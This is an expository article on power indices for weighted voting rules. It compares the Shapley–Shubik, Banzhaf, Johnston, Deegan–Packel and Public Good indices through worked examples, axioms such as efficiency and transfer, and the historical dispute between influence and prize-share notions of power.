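# Criteria for a reasonable power index: which are accepted, which are disputed, and what they rule out

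## Voting rules, power indices and the idea of a criterion

A power index assigns each voter a number for how much influence a decision rule gives them. Political scientists, economists and mathematicians apply such indices to bodies where some members' votes count more than others', such as the Council of the European Union, the US Electoral College, the UN Security Council and shareholder meetings. The indices measure a priori power, which follows from the decision rule alone and ignores voters' preferences, alliances and debating skill. They are therefore of little help in forecasting a particular vote. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017) recommends them for institutional questions, such as who gains and who loses when a council changes its rules.

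Dozens of power indices exist, and they give different results. Most applied work uses the Shapley–Shubik index or the Banzhaf index. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), a study of voting in the EU Council, calculates both, and *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review that covers corporate control, discusses the Johnston index alongside them. Since the 1950s, theorists have responded to these differences by proposing criteria that any reasonable index should satisfy. Some are widely accepted and others are disputed.

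### Rules with and without weights

Suppose a committee of three decides by simple majority, and its members hold 47, 36 and 17 per cent of the votes. The largest member has almost three times the weight of the smallest. Yet any two members can pass a proposal together, since even 36 and 17 make 53, and nobody can pass one alone. Kurz (2018), in *Which Criteria Qualify Power Indices for Applications*, concludes that all three members arguably have the same influence. He adds that the weights could just as well be 2, 49 and 49, or 40, 15 and 45, without changing which groups win. Holler and Napel (2004) call this poor fit between votes and voting power the main motivation for studying power indices.

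The fit between votes and power can be worse. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (Kaniovski and Kurz, 2015) gives an example in which four voters have 47, 46, 5 and 2 votes and the quota is 51. Any two of the three largest voters can win together, so the voter with 5 votes has the same role as those with 47 and 46. The voter with 2 votes never affects the outcome.

Let N be the set of voters. A coalition is any subset of N, interpreted as the voters who say yes to a proposal. A simple game is a yes-or-no decision rule given by a list of winning coalitions that meets three conditions: the empty coalition loses, the coalition of all voters wins, and a winning coalition still wins when members are added. The notation v(S) = 1 means that coalition S wins in the game v, and v(S) = 0 means that it loses. A weighted game [q; w1, ..., wn] is a simple game in which a coalition wins when its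 members' weights add up to at least the quota q.

Some voting rules can be expressed with weights even though they don't mention them. A proposal in the UN Security Council, for example, needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If one ignores abstentions, as Napel does, this rule is equivalent to a weighted game with quota 39, in which each permanent member has weight 7 and each of the other ten members has weight 1. The five permanent members and four others have a total weight of exactly 39, while all the members except one permanent member have only 38.

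Other rules cannot be represented by weights and a quota. In an example from Kurz, two parents and two children decide on a weekend trip, and a proposal passes if at least one parent and at least one child agree. The father and daughter can pass a proposal together, as can the mother and son, but the two parents alone cannot, nor can the two children alone. If weights existed, the four weights would have to add up to at least twice the quota, because the two winning pairs together contain each person once. The two losing pairs also contain each person once, so the same sum would have to be less than twice the quota, which is a contradiction. Napel names the qualified majority rule of the EU Council and the amendment procedure of the Canadian constitution as real rules of this kind.

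A few more terms describe a voter's place in a simple game:

- A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that loses if any one member leaves.
- A critical voter is a member whose departure turns a winning coalition into a losing one. In a minimal winning coalition every member is critical, while a larger winning coalition may have only some critical members, or none.
- A null player (some authors write "dummy") is critical in no coalition, like the voter with 2 votes above.
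- A blocker (or veto player) is a voter without whom no coalition wins, like a permanent member of the Security Council.
- Voter i dominates voter j if i can replace j in any winning coalition that lacks i and the coalition still wins.

In a weighted game, a voter dominates any other voter with equal or smaller weight, so any two voters are comparable. Two voters can dominate each other, as any two of the members with 47, 36 and 17 per cent do. In the family, neither the father nor the daughter dominates the other. Replacing the daughter with the father turns the winning pair of mother and daughter into a losing one, and replacing the father with the daughter does the same to the winning pair of father and son.

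Under the definition Kurz uses, a power index is a function from simple games to lists of numbers, one per voter. Two sets of weights that produce the same winning coalitions must therefore give each voter the same power. The Colomer index does not qualify, because it credits the critical members of a coalition in proportion to their weights.

### Five indices on one small game

The smallest game that separates the well-known indices is [3; 2, 1, 1]. Voter A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a proposal needs three. The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC, so A is a blocker. Both members are critical in AB and AC. Only A is critical in ABC, because the coalition still wins if either B or C leaves, though not if both do.

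Let n be the number of voters and |S| the number of members of coalition S. Let C<sub>i</sub> be the set of coalitions in which voter i is critical, and M<sub>i</sub> the set of minimal winning coalitions that contain i.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, two game theorists, introduced their index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). The Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that a voter is the one who makes the coalition win when voters join in random order:

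$$SS_i = \sum_{S \in C_i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}$$

The numerator counts the orders in which the other members of S come first, then i, then everybody else. Three voters can line up in six ways. A casts the deciding vote in the four orders where A comes second or third. When A comes first, the second voter casts it. The result is 4/6 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which the geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose and the lawyer John Banzhaf found independently, is the probability that a voter is critical when all the others vote yes or no by a fair coin:

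$$PB_i = \frac{|C_i|}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways in which the other voters can divide. For A there are four, and A's vote decides the matter in all of them except the one where B and C both vote no. B's vote decides only when A votes yes and C votes no. The values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4. Many applications want shares, and so divide each voter's value by the total. This yields the normalised Banzhaf index:

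$$NB_i = \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_j |C_j|}$$

Here A is critical three times and B and C once each, so the index is 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

The Johnston index gives each coalition one unit of credit and divides it equally among the coalition's critical members. Let c(S) be the number of critical voters in S, and K the number of coalitions that have at least one:

$$J_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{S \in C_i} \frac{1}{c(S)}$$

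A gets 1/2 from AB, 1/2 from AC and 1 from ABC, where only A is critical. B and C get 1/2 each. Dividing by three, the number of coalitions, gives A 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each. Kurz (2014) also points out in *The Inverse Problem for Power Distributions in Committees* that these values match the Shapley–Shubik index, but the match is a coincidence of this small game.

Two more indices look only at minimal winning coalitions. In the Deegan–Packel index each of these is equally likely and divides one unit equally among its members. If m is the number of minimal winning coalitions in the game, then

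$$DP_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{S \in M_i} \frac{1}{|S|}$$

The Public Good Index, which the economist Manfred Holler proposed, starts from the idea that winning produces something every member enjoys in full, so there is nothing to divide. One counts the minimal winning coalitions that contain each voter and turns the counts into shares:

$$PGI_i = \frac{|M_i|}{\sum_j |M_j|}$$

In the small game, the minimal winning coalitions are AB and AC. A belongs to both coalitions, while B and C belong to one each, so both indices give 1/2 to A and 1/4 each to B and C.

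| Measure | A | B | C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Shubik | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Johnston | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Penrose–Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Public Good | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Freixas and Pons (2019), in *A probabilistic unified approach for power indices in simple games*, explain such differences with a model in which one winning coalition forms and its critical members share a prize equally. An index then depends on which coalitions can form and how likely each one is. If every coalition with a critical voter is equally likely, the expected shares are the Johnston index. If a coalition's likelihood is proportional to its number of critical voters, they are the normalised Banzhaf index. The same two assumptions, restricted to minimal winning coalitions, produce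 the Deegan–Packel index and the Public Good Index respectively.

In [3; 2, 1, 1] the indices then differ only in the probability p that they give to ABC forming, which the voting rule does not determine. A gets half of the prize in AB or AC and all of it in ABC, so A can expect (1 + p)/2. The value of p is 1/3 under the Johnston assumption, 1/5 under the Banzhaf assumption, and 0 for the two indices that admit only minimal winning coalitions. Shapley–Shubik also fits, with p equal to 1/3, since A arrives last, and so completes ABC, in a third of the orders.

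### Four properties, and two uses for them

A criterion lets us choose among such numbers without first adopting a model of how coalitions form. Four properties come up in almost every discussion. Here g<sub>i</sub>(v) is the number that an index g assigns to voter i in the game v.

- Symmetry: relabelling the voters relabels their power values and changes nothing else. Formally, let τ be a relabelling and τv the game in which τ(S) wins exactly when S wins in v. Then g<sub>τ(i)</sub>(τv) = g<sub>i</sub>(v). In [3; 2, 1, 1] it demands that B and C get the same number, because swapping them leaves the game as it was.
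- Positivity: g<sub>i</sub>(v) ≥ 0 for every voter, and g<sub>i</sub>(v) > 0 for at least one. In this game it demands that none of A, B and C gets less than zero and that they do not all get zero.
- Null player property: g<sub>i</sub>(v) = 0 whenever i is a null player in v. In this game it demands nothing, since each voter is critical somewhere.
- Efficiency: the values g<sub>i</sub>(v) add up to 1 in every game. In this game it demands that the numbers for A, B and C sum to 1, which rules out the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and its total of 5/4.

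Kurz considers all four essential for nearly every application. Braham and Steffen (2002), in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*, report agreement in the literature on a slightly different set: symmetry, zero power for null players, and the requirement that adding a null player leave everyone else's power unchanged. They omit efficiency because they see no intuitive reason why amounts of power should sum to one. This omission matters less in practice than it seems to, since dividing by the total makes any positive index efficient. Napel warns, however, that doing this to the Penrose–Banzhaf measure destroys its meaning as a probability.

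The four conditions allow many different indices. In [3; 2, 1, 1], they require B and C to have equal shares and the three shares to add up to 1, but A's share can still be anything from 0 to 1. An index could satisfy all four conditions and give A a share of 0, even though no proposal passes without A.

Theorists use properties like these in two ways. One is to treat them as axioms and derive an index from them. A proof that exactly one index satisfies a set of axioms is called a characterisation. Symmetry, efficiency and the null player property are not enough to determine a unique index. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) recounts that they single out the Shapley–Shubik index when combined with the transfer axiom, which ties the values of two games to the values of their union and intersection.

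A property can also serve as a postulate, a condition for testing an existing index. When an index violates a postulate, researchers call the violation a paradox, a word that Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, find somewhat exaggerated. The same property can be both an axiom and a postulate. For example, the null player property is an axiom in the characterisation just mentioned and a postulate when used to test a new index.

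According to Braham and Steffen, the testing became popular because no set of axioms that singles out one measure is both complete and intuitively compelling, so researchers try to narrow the candidates by eliminating those that violate some reasonable property. Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, thinks the informal notion of power behind a formula must be coherent, and the formula's mathematical behaviour must be reasonable for that notion. He concludes that a property may be essential for one notion of power and irrelevant to another, so a postulate can disqualify an index only after one has said what the index is supposed to measure.

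A somewhat larger game shows how much is left for such postulates to settle. Kurz (2018), in *The Power of the Largest Player*, describes four property owners with shares of 50, 26, 15 and 9 per cent who decide by a two-thirds majority. The only winning coalitions without a surplus member are the largest owner with the second largest, and the largest owner with the two smallest. Kurz lists the values of the Shapley–Shubik, normalised Banzhaf and Public Good indices. The Johnston and Deegan–Packel values follow from the formulas above.

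| Index (values in per cent) | 50% owner | 26% owner | 15% owner | 9% owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Shubik | 58.3 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Johnston | 56.7 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 50.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Deegan–Packel | 41.7 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Public Good | 40.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

All five indices are symmetric, positive and efficient, and give null players zero, but no two of them agree here. The Public Good Index gives the owner of 26 per cent the same power as the owner of 9 per cent, although the first needs only one ally to pass a proposal and the second needs two. Choosing among the indices therefore requires further criteria.

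## 1946 to 1971: the first indices and the dispute over what is measured

The indices for the four property owners disagree partly because they were meant to measure different quantities. Between 1946 and 1971 a geneticist, two game theorists, a lawyer and a sociologist proposed ways to measure the power a voting rule gives its members. By power, some meant a member's chance of changing the decision, and others meant the share a member can expect of whatever the winners get. The two quantities call for different criteria, especially on whether the values must sum to 1, but theorists had no names for them until 1998.

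### Penrose's chance of being on the winning side

Lionel Penrose published his measure in 1946, soon after the founding of the United Nations, and used it to consider how much voting power each country should have in a world assembly. In their history of the subject, *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) call his article the first properly scientific discussion of voting power. Penrose assumed that the other voters each say yes or no with equal probability, independently of one another. His measure is a voter's chance of being on the winning side minus one half, because even a voter with no influence agrees with the result half the time.

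Let r<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the outcome goes the way voter i votes, and PB<sub>i</sub> the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, the probability that i's vote decides the matter. Penrose's identity connects them:

$$r_i - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,PB_i$$

Penrose gave no proof, but the argument is short. With probability PB<sub>i</sub>, the others divide so that i's vote decides the outcome, and i is then certain to be on the winning side. Otherwise the others have already decided the outcome, and i agrees with it half the time. So r<sub>i</sub> equals PB<sub>i</sub> + (1 − PB<sub>i</sub>)/2, which rearranges to the identity. In [3; 2, 1, 1], A's vote is decisive with probability 3/4, so A is on the winning side with probability 7/8, while B and C are each on it with probability 5/8. Penrose's 1946 measure therefore gives A 3/8. He doubled the measure in a short book of 1952, making it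 equal to PB<sub>i</sub>.

His definition implies symmetry and the null player property. Every voter decides by tossing a fair coin, so only the voting rule can make their power differ, and a null player wins exactly half the time, which gives it zero power. The definition does not imply efficiency. In this game the Penrose–Banzhaf powers add up to 5/4, which is the average number of voters who could each have reversed the result by switching sides.

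Felsenthal and Machover report that Penrose's name hardly appears in the mainstream literature before the late 1990s, and several authors rediscovered parts of his work. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae looked for voting rules that minimise a voter's chance of being on the losing side. Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley noted in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979) that Rae's quantity was the Banzhaf measure in another form.

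### Shapley and Shubik's prize

Game theorists came to voting by another route. In 1953 Shapley defined a value for cooperative games, in which players can make binding agreements and share what they earn. Such a game specifies, for every coalition S, an amount v(S) that its members can secure together, in a form they can pass to one another, such as money. The Shapley value divides v(N), the amount that all players can secure together. A simple game fits this format if a winning coalition earns 1 and a losing coalition earns 0. All players together then earn 1, so their shares add up to 1. This property, called efficiency, entered the theory of voting as a result of this accounting.

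The framework does not specify what the unit consists of when a committee votes. Shapley answered in 1962 that "the acquisition of power is the payoff". *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) interprets the index as measuring a participant's chance of being the last member added to a minimal winning coalition, presumably an attractive position.

Shapley and Shubik based their case on the claim that any scheme for dividing power among the members of a committee either yields their index or leads to logical inconsistency. In a note in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, they write that any other scheme would conflict with symmetry or with additivity, the condition that a system made of two independent parts should have the same power distribution as the parts evaluated separately. They cite Shapley's 1953 article for the proof. Their case did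 not depend on voters lining up in random order, which they called "just a convenient conceptual device".

### Why the uniqueness claim fails

Shapley's proof concerns all cooperative games and depends on adding games together. The sum of two games v and w gives each coalition S the amount v(S) + w(S), and additivity requires a player's value in the sum to equal their value in v plus their value in w.

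The game [3; 2, 1, 1] shows how this works. Let u<sub>AB</sub> be the rule under which a proposal needs both A and B while C does not matter, and define u<sub>AC</sub> and u<sub>ABC</sub> likewise. Symmetry, efficiency and the null player property settle these three games at once: A and B get 1/2 each in u<sub>AB</sub>, A and C get 1/2 each in u<sub>AC</sub>, and all three get 1/3 in u<sub>ABC</sub>. If v stands for [3; 2, 1, 1], a check of each coalition confirms that

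$$v + u_{ABC} = u_{AB} + u_{AC}$$

By additivity, A's value in v must be 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B's must be 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6, which are their Shapley–Shubik values. Every cooperative game breaks up into such pieces, so Shapley's theorem holds for all of them.

However, the sum on each side of the equation is not a voting rule, because the coalition of all three voters earns 2 and a yes-or-no rule can give a coalition only 0 or 1. The sum of two simple games is never a simple game, since the coalition of all voters wins in both and so earns 2. The system of two independent parts in Shapley and Shubik's note is not a simple game either, because a coalition that controls one part earns 1 and a coalition that controls both earns 2.

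For an index that covers only simple games, additivity thus rules out nothing. The normalised Banzhaf index satisfies symmetry, efficiency and the null player property, gives A 3/5 instead of 2/3, and leads to no contradiction. Felsenthal and Machover call the 1954 claim false and the reference to the earlier proof misleading at best. Dubey proved a correct uniqueness theorem in 1975, but he had to replace additivity with a different condition, which they find "by no means compelling" for a measure of voting power. They add that readers, especially those without mathematical training, had little reason to doubt two such authorities.

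### Banzhaf's and Coleman's objections

John Banzhaf took up the subject because of American constitutional law. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1962 and 1964 that one person's vote should be worth as much as another's, as far as possible, and one proposed remedy was to give legislators from larger districts more votes. In 1965 Banzhaf set out to show that this would not work. He measured a legislator's power by the number of voting combinations in which that legislator could change the outcome, and compared legislators by the ratio of these numbers. He rejected the Shapley–Shubik index because he thought that treating legislators as players who maximise their expected winnings required "unnecessary and unreasonable assumptions about the legislative process".

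Banzhaf's definition of power changed over the next three years. In 1965 he disclaimed any assumption about how likely the voting combinations were, which left him without a reason for counting them equally. In *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968), on the Electoral College, he treated them as equally likely and defined a voter's power as the fraction of combinations in which that voter can alter the outcome, which is Penrose's measure of 1952. By then he also described his method as essentially similar to Shapley and Shubik's. This helped to hide his original disagreement with them, and Felsenthal and Machover consider the description a mistake.

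The sociologist James Coleman stated the objection more fully in 1971. He wrote that Shapley and Shubik treat a vote as a division of spoils among the winners, but the question is usually whether a group will take a certain action. The people who voted for a law cannot split its consequences among themselves at will. If a parliament bans a pesticide, members who voted against the ban live under it too.

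Coleman therefore replaced one index with three quantities. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman 1968), an earlier version of the article, counts every group of yes voters once, regardless of voting order. The power of a collectivity to act is the proportion of these groups that win. A member's power to prevent action is the probability that changing their vote to no would defeat a proposal, given that it passes. A member's power to initiate action is the probability that changing their vote to yes would pass a proposal, given that it fails.

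In [3; 2, 1, 1] three of the eight possible groups win, so the power to act is 3/8. A is a blocker, so its power to prevent is 1, and its power to initiate is 3/5. B and C each have a power to prevent of 1/3 and a power to initiate of 1/5. A's Penrose–Banzhaf value, 3/4, is the weighted average of its power to prevent and its power to initiate, with weight 3/8 for the cases in which a proposal passes and 5/8 for those in which it fails. Coleman did not combine his measures in this way, which Felsenthal and Machover find puzzling.

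Coleman's power to act measures how easily a body can pass a resolution, which no division of power into shares can show. He found that the structure of the UN Security Council nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlargement made matters worse. The original Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of the five permanent members. If abstentions count as no votes, 57 of the 2,048 possible groups could pass a resolution, or 2.8 per cent. With fifteen members and nine votes, the figure is 848 of 32,768, or 2.6 per cent. The Shapley–Shubik values add up to 1 in both cases, so their total does not reflect the fall.

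### I-power and P-power

In 1998, Felsenthal, Machover and the mathematician William Zwicker named the two ideas I-power and P-power. I-power is a voter's potential influence over whether a proposal passes. P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning coalition obtains. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, describe how voters behave under each. Under I-power, they vote on a proposal's merits, and the result affects everyone, however they voted. Under P-power, they want to be among the winners, so they bargain and make binding agreements about the prize.

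Bargaining of this kind makes no sense under a secret ballot, because nobody can check who kept the agreement, yet members of a committee that votes in secret surely still have voting power. Bargaining over a prize is also hard to apply to the family that decides on a weekend trip, because father and daughter can win, and so can mother and son, but the two pairs cannot both collect the same prize. The family's procedure still works as a rule for accepting or rejecting one proposal at a time.

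The two notions also treat efficiency differently. If power is a share of a fixed prize and the winners hand out all of it, the shares must sum to 1. Anyone who accepts P-power therefore has a reason for efficiency beyond mathematical convenience. Voters' chances of being decisive need not sum to 1, because more than one voter can be decisive in the same division. When A and B pass a proposal against C in [3; 2, 1, 1], for example, either could have stopped it, so the division counts towards the power of both.

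Machover compares two committees of seven. If a proposal needs all seven votes, a member decides the outcome only when the other six vote yes, and the Penrose–Banzhaf value is 1/64. If four votes are enough, a member decides the outcome whenever the other six split evenly, which happens in 20 of 64 cases, and the value is 5/16. Members of the second committee therefore have twenty times as much influence, but an efficient and symmetric index must give everyone 1/7 in both. Machover sees no fault in this for P-power, because the voting rule contains no information about the size of the prize.

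A voter does not necessarily prefer the rule that gives them more influence. Machover notes that a member who expects to agree with the others about half the time will choose majority rule, while one who expects to oppose them will choose unanimity, where each member has a veto.

### Must the values sum to 1?

Efficiency can also be defended more simply, without reference to prizes. Dividing each player's value by the total makes any positive index efficient, so the property only fixes the scale, as percentages do. Kurz considers it relevant for measuring the relative distribution of power. Kaniovski and Kurz include efficiency among the properties of what they call a coherent measure of power, and report that most researchers expect an index to be at least coherent.

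This defence holds within a single voting rule. In [3; 2, 1, 1], A has three times B's power whether one writes 3/4 and 1/4 or 3/5 and 1/5, so either pair is enough for someone who only wants to know who has more power. In that case, efficiency also hardly narrows the choice of index.

The trouble starts when one compares two rules given by Felsenthal and Machover, [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] and [3; 1, 1, 1, 1]. Under the first, the fourth voter has no vote, and a proposal needs all of the other three. Under the second, the fourth voter also has one vote, and any three of the four can pass a proposal.

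Under the first rule, voter 1 decides the outcome when voters 2 and 3 both say yes, which has probability 1/4. Under the second, voter 1 decides it when exactly two of the other three voters say yes, and the probability rises to 3/8. The total for all voters doubles from 3/4 to 3/2, and voter 1's share of it falls from a third to a quarter.

| Voter 1 | [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] | [3; 1, 1, 1, 1] |
| --- | --- | --- |
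| Chance of being on the winning side | 5/8 | 11/16 |
| Penrose–Banzhaf measure | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/3 | 1/4 |

If the committee divides a fixed prize, voter 1 should expect less because there is now a fourth claimant, but if it decides on laws, voter 1 gets the desired result more often than before. The fall in the normalised Banzhaf index therefore does not show that voter 1 has lost influence. Felsenthal and Machover report that users of the index commonly inferred such losses when they compared a voter's position under two rules.

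The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made this mistake in 1999, when they argued against applying power indices to the EU Council. One of their examples was a bloc of four Mediterranean governments. Voting separately, the four had normalised Banzhaf values that added up to about 0.32, but as a bloc they would have had 0.247. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would ever form a bloc that reduced their power. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the question would be reasonable if the values were shares of a prize, but the calculations concerned influence. The bloc's Penrose–Banzhaf value would have been 0.355, against a sum of 0.325 for its members. They put little weight on this second comparison, because a sum of overlapping probabilities does not measure a group's joint influence.

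They had made the same error themselves. In 1995 they rejected the normalised Banzhaf index because, under it, a voter can lose power by taking over another voter's votes. Three years later they withdrew the objection because such a voter gains influence in absolute terms, and only its share of the total can shrink.

Normalising also erases the difference between Coleman's measures. In [3; 2, 1, 1] the powers to prevent action are 1, 1/3 and 1/3, and the powers to initiate it are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Dividing each set by its total gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 in both cases, so a reader can no longer tell that A has a veto. Felsenthal and Machover blame normalisation for the widespread view that Coleman had merely repeated Banzhaf.

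Dubey and Shapley warned in 1979 that the usual normalisation is "not as innocent as it seems", and preferred to work with the probabilities. The philosopher Peter Morriss went further and wanted to abandon the normalised index altogether. Felsenthal and Machover think that too severe, and consider the index useful for some purposes if handled with care. Their position seems right. The normalised index is sound as a statement about shares within one rule, but efficiency cannot be a test of every reasonable measure of power, because it would exclude the Penrose–Banzhaf measure for being a probability.

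### Indices that mix the two notions

Felsenthal and Machover used the same distinction to reject two other indices, whose values they think correspond to neither notion. The first is R. J. Johnston's. In 1977 he had used the Banzhaf index to study European institutions, and the political scientist Michael Laver objected that parties which can each destroy a coalition should share the credit for it. Johnston accepted this and divided one point among the critical members of each coalition. Felsenthal and Machover think he took a good index of influence and corrected it as though the points were money to be shared out, so that the result "lacks any coherent justification".

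They argue that the mixing went the other way with the Public Good Index. Holler replaced the divided prize of the Deegan–Packel index with a public good but kept the restriction to minimal winning coalitions. The restriction makes some sense for a divided prize, since members get more if they exclude anyone they do not need. Machover asks why they would bother when the prize is a public good and another beneficiary does not reduce what they get. He also asks what happens in [4; 3, 2, 1, 1] if the first three voters pass a proposal together. The first voter can win with either the second or the third alone, so it is unclear which of those two is supposed to enjoy the good.

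Holler (2019) replies in *The Story of the Poor Public Good Index* that his critics have put the index in the wrong category. He argues that it belongs with I-power, because nobody takes a share of a public good and he divides by the total only to standardise the counts. Dan Felsenthal found in 2016 that the index violates four of six postulates for P-power. Holler takes this as a sign that it should be removed from the list of P-power indices, not discarded. He also points to an inconsistency in Felsenthal and Machover, who describe the calculations of Luther Martin, a delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, as broadly a matter of I-power and say that Martin's implicit measure comes closest to Holler's.

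Holler defends the restriction to minimal winning coalitions by arguing that only voters who are necessary for a coalition's success bring the public good about, and that surplus members invite free-riding. He says coalitions with surplus members may well form, but through luck, shared preferences or tradition rather than power. He also cites the economist František Turnovec, who showed that one can interpret both the Shapley–Shubik and the Banzhaf formulas as either kind of power, so the mathematics alone does not determine which notion an index expresses.

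Holler's reply answers the complaint about sharing, but as a measure of I-power the index faces another test. When all three voters in [3; 2, 1, 1] say yes, A alone could still stop the proposal. This is plainly influence over the outcome, but the Public Good Index leaves it out because B or C is superfluous. Machover requires an index of relative I-power to come from a meaningful measure of absolute influence, as the normalised Banzhaf index does. He finds that the Public Good Index fails this condition, along with the Shapley–Shubik, Deegan–Packel and Johnston indices. Holler's causal argument could supply a different standard of influence, but philosophers do not agree on it. Holler reports that Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who studied causation in collective decisions, adopted a weaker test of what counts as a cause and arrived at the Banzhaf index.

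Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano, in *Voting power: notes for a revision of the paradigm*, propose to start from the type of committee instead of the word "power". If a committee can only accept or reject outside proposals, the natural question is how often a voter gets the result they want, which was Penrose's starting point. If it can amend a proposal while looking for an agreement that everybody accepts, the question is how much bargaining strength the voting rule gives each member. Many real committees do both at different times, so the same council may need different measures for different parts of its agenda.

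## 1975 to 2026: theorems that single out one index

Shapley and Shubik claimed in 1954 that theirs was the only consistent index, but the proof they cited did not cover voting rules. Dubey (1975) supplied the missing proof in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*. He showed that Shapley's axioms still fix a single value on a wider class of yes-or-no games, in which an extra supporter may turn a win into a loss. Additivity applies there because two such games with no winning coalition in common add up to a third. On simple games the same axioms do not fix a unique value, so Dubey replaced additivity with a variant that, together with the other axioms, singles out the Shapley–Shubik index.

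Most later theorems start with a few conditions that almost every index meets, such as symmetry and the null player property, and add one axiom that singles out a particular index. Few theorists object to the shared conditions, so the case for the index depends on the added axiom.

### Dubey's proof

Dubey's variant uses two ways of combining voting rules. In the union of v and w, written v ∨ w, a coalition wins if it wins in at least one of the two. In the intersection, v ∧ w, it wins only if it wins in both. The union and the intersection of two simple games are always simple games, whereas their sum never is. The transfer axiom, as Robert Weber later called it, requires for every voter that

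$$g(v \vee w) + g(v \wedge w) = g(v) + g(w)$$

The proof starts with unanimity games, written u<sub>T</sub>. These are rules with a single minimal winning coalition T, so a coalition wins exactly when it contains all of T. Voters outside T are null players and get zero. The members of T have identical roles, so by symmetry they get equal values, and by efficiency these add up to 1. Each member therefore gets 1/|T|.

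Every other simple game is a union of unanimity games, one for each minimal winning coalition, because a coalition wins exactly when it contains one of these. The minimal winning coalitions of [3; 2, 1, 1] are AB and AC, so the rule is the union of u<sub>AB</sub> and u<sub>AC</sub>. A coalition wins in both only if it contains A, B and C, which makes their intersection u<sub>ABC</sub>. The transfer axiom then leaves no choice:

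$$\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right)+\left(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12\right)-\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)=\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16\right)$$

The arithmetic is the same as in Shapley's argument from additivity, but each vector is now the value of an actual voting rule.

A rule with more minimal winning coalitions needs repeated use of the axiom. If these are T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>k</sub>, the result is

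$$g(v)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq L\subseteq\{1,\dots,k\}}(-1)^{|L|+1}\,g\!\left(u_{\bigcup_{l\in L}T_l}\right)$$

For [4; 3, 2, 1, 1], whose minimal winning coalitions are 12, 13, 14 and 234, the sum has fifteen terms. Eight of them concern the unanimity game of all four voters and cancel each other. The remaining seven give 1/2 to the first voter and 1/6 to each of the others.

So far this shows only that at most one index can satisfy the four axioms. The Shapley–Shubik index does satisfy them. It satisfies transfer because it is a weighted sum of a voter's contributions v(S) − v(S without i), with the same weights in every game, and any coalition's values in the union and intersection games have the same sum as its values in v and w. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure satisfies transfer for the same reason and fails only efficiency.

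The normalised Banzhaf, Johnston, Deegan–Packel and Public Good indices satisfy every axiom except transfer. Because they all agree with Shapley–Shubik on unanimity games, the transfer axiom would require them to give A 2/3 in [3; 2, 1, 1]. The normalised Banzhaf index gives A 3/5, and the Deegan–Packel and Public Good indices give 1/2. The Johnston index gives A 2/3, but it violates the axiom in the game of the four property owners, where it gives the largest owner 56.7 per cent instead of 58.3.

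### What the transfer axiom assumes

The axiom is hard to judge when stated as an equation about unions and intersections. Felsenthal and Machover did not find it compelling for voting power, and *Equity properties of the Shapley value as a power index* (Malawski, 2002) called it mathematically convenient but without a natural interpretation. *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (Dubey, Einy and Haimanko, 2005) restated it in a form that is easier to assess. If the same winning coalitions are added to two different rules, each voter's power must change by the same amount in both.

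If A and C become able to pass a proposal without B, u<sub>AB</sub> turns into [3; 2, 1, 1] and u<sub>ABC</sub> turns into u<sub>AC</sub>. The table shows how much A, B and C gain or lose.

| Index | AC added to u<sub>AB</sub> | AC added to u<sub>ABC</sub> |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Shubik | +1/6, −1/3, +1/6 | +1/6, −1/3, +1/6 |
| Penrose–Banzhaf | +1/4, −1/4, +1/4 | +1/4, −1/4, +1/4 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | +1/10, −3/10, +1/5 | +1/6, −1/3, +1/6 |

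For power as influence (I-power), the axiom is easy to defend. The new winning coalition changes the outcome only when A and C say yes and B says no. A and C each become critical in that coalition, and B is no longer critical when all three say yes. If voters toss coins, each change shifts that voter's probability of being critical by 1/4, whatever the rest of the rule looks like.

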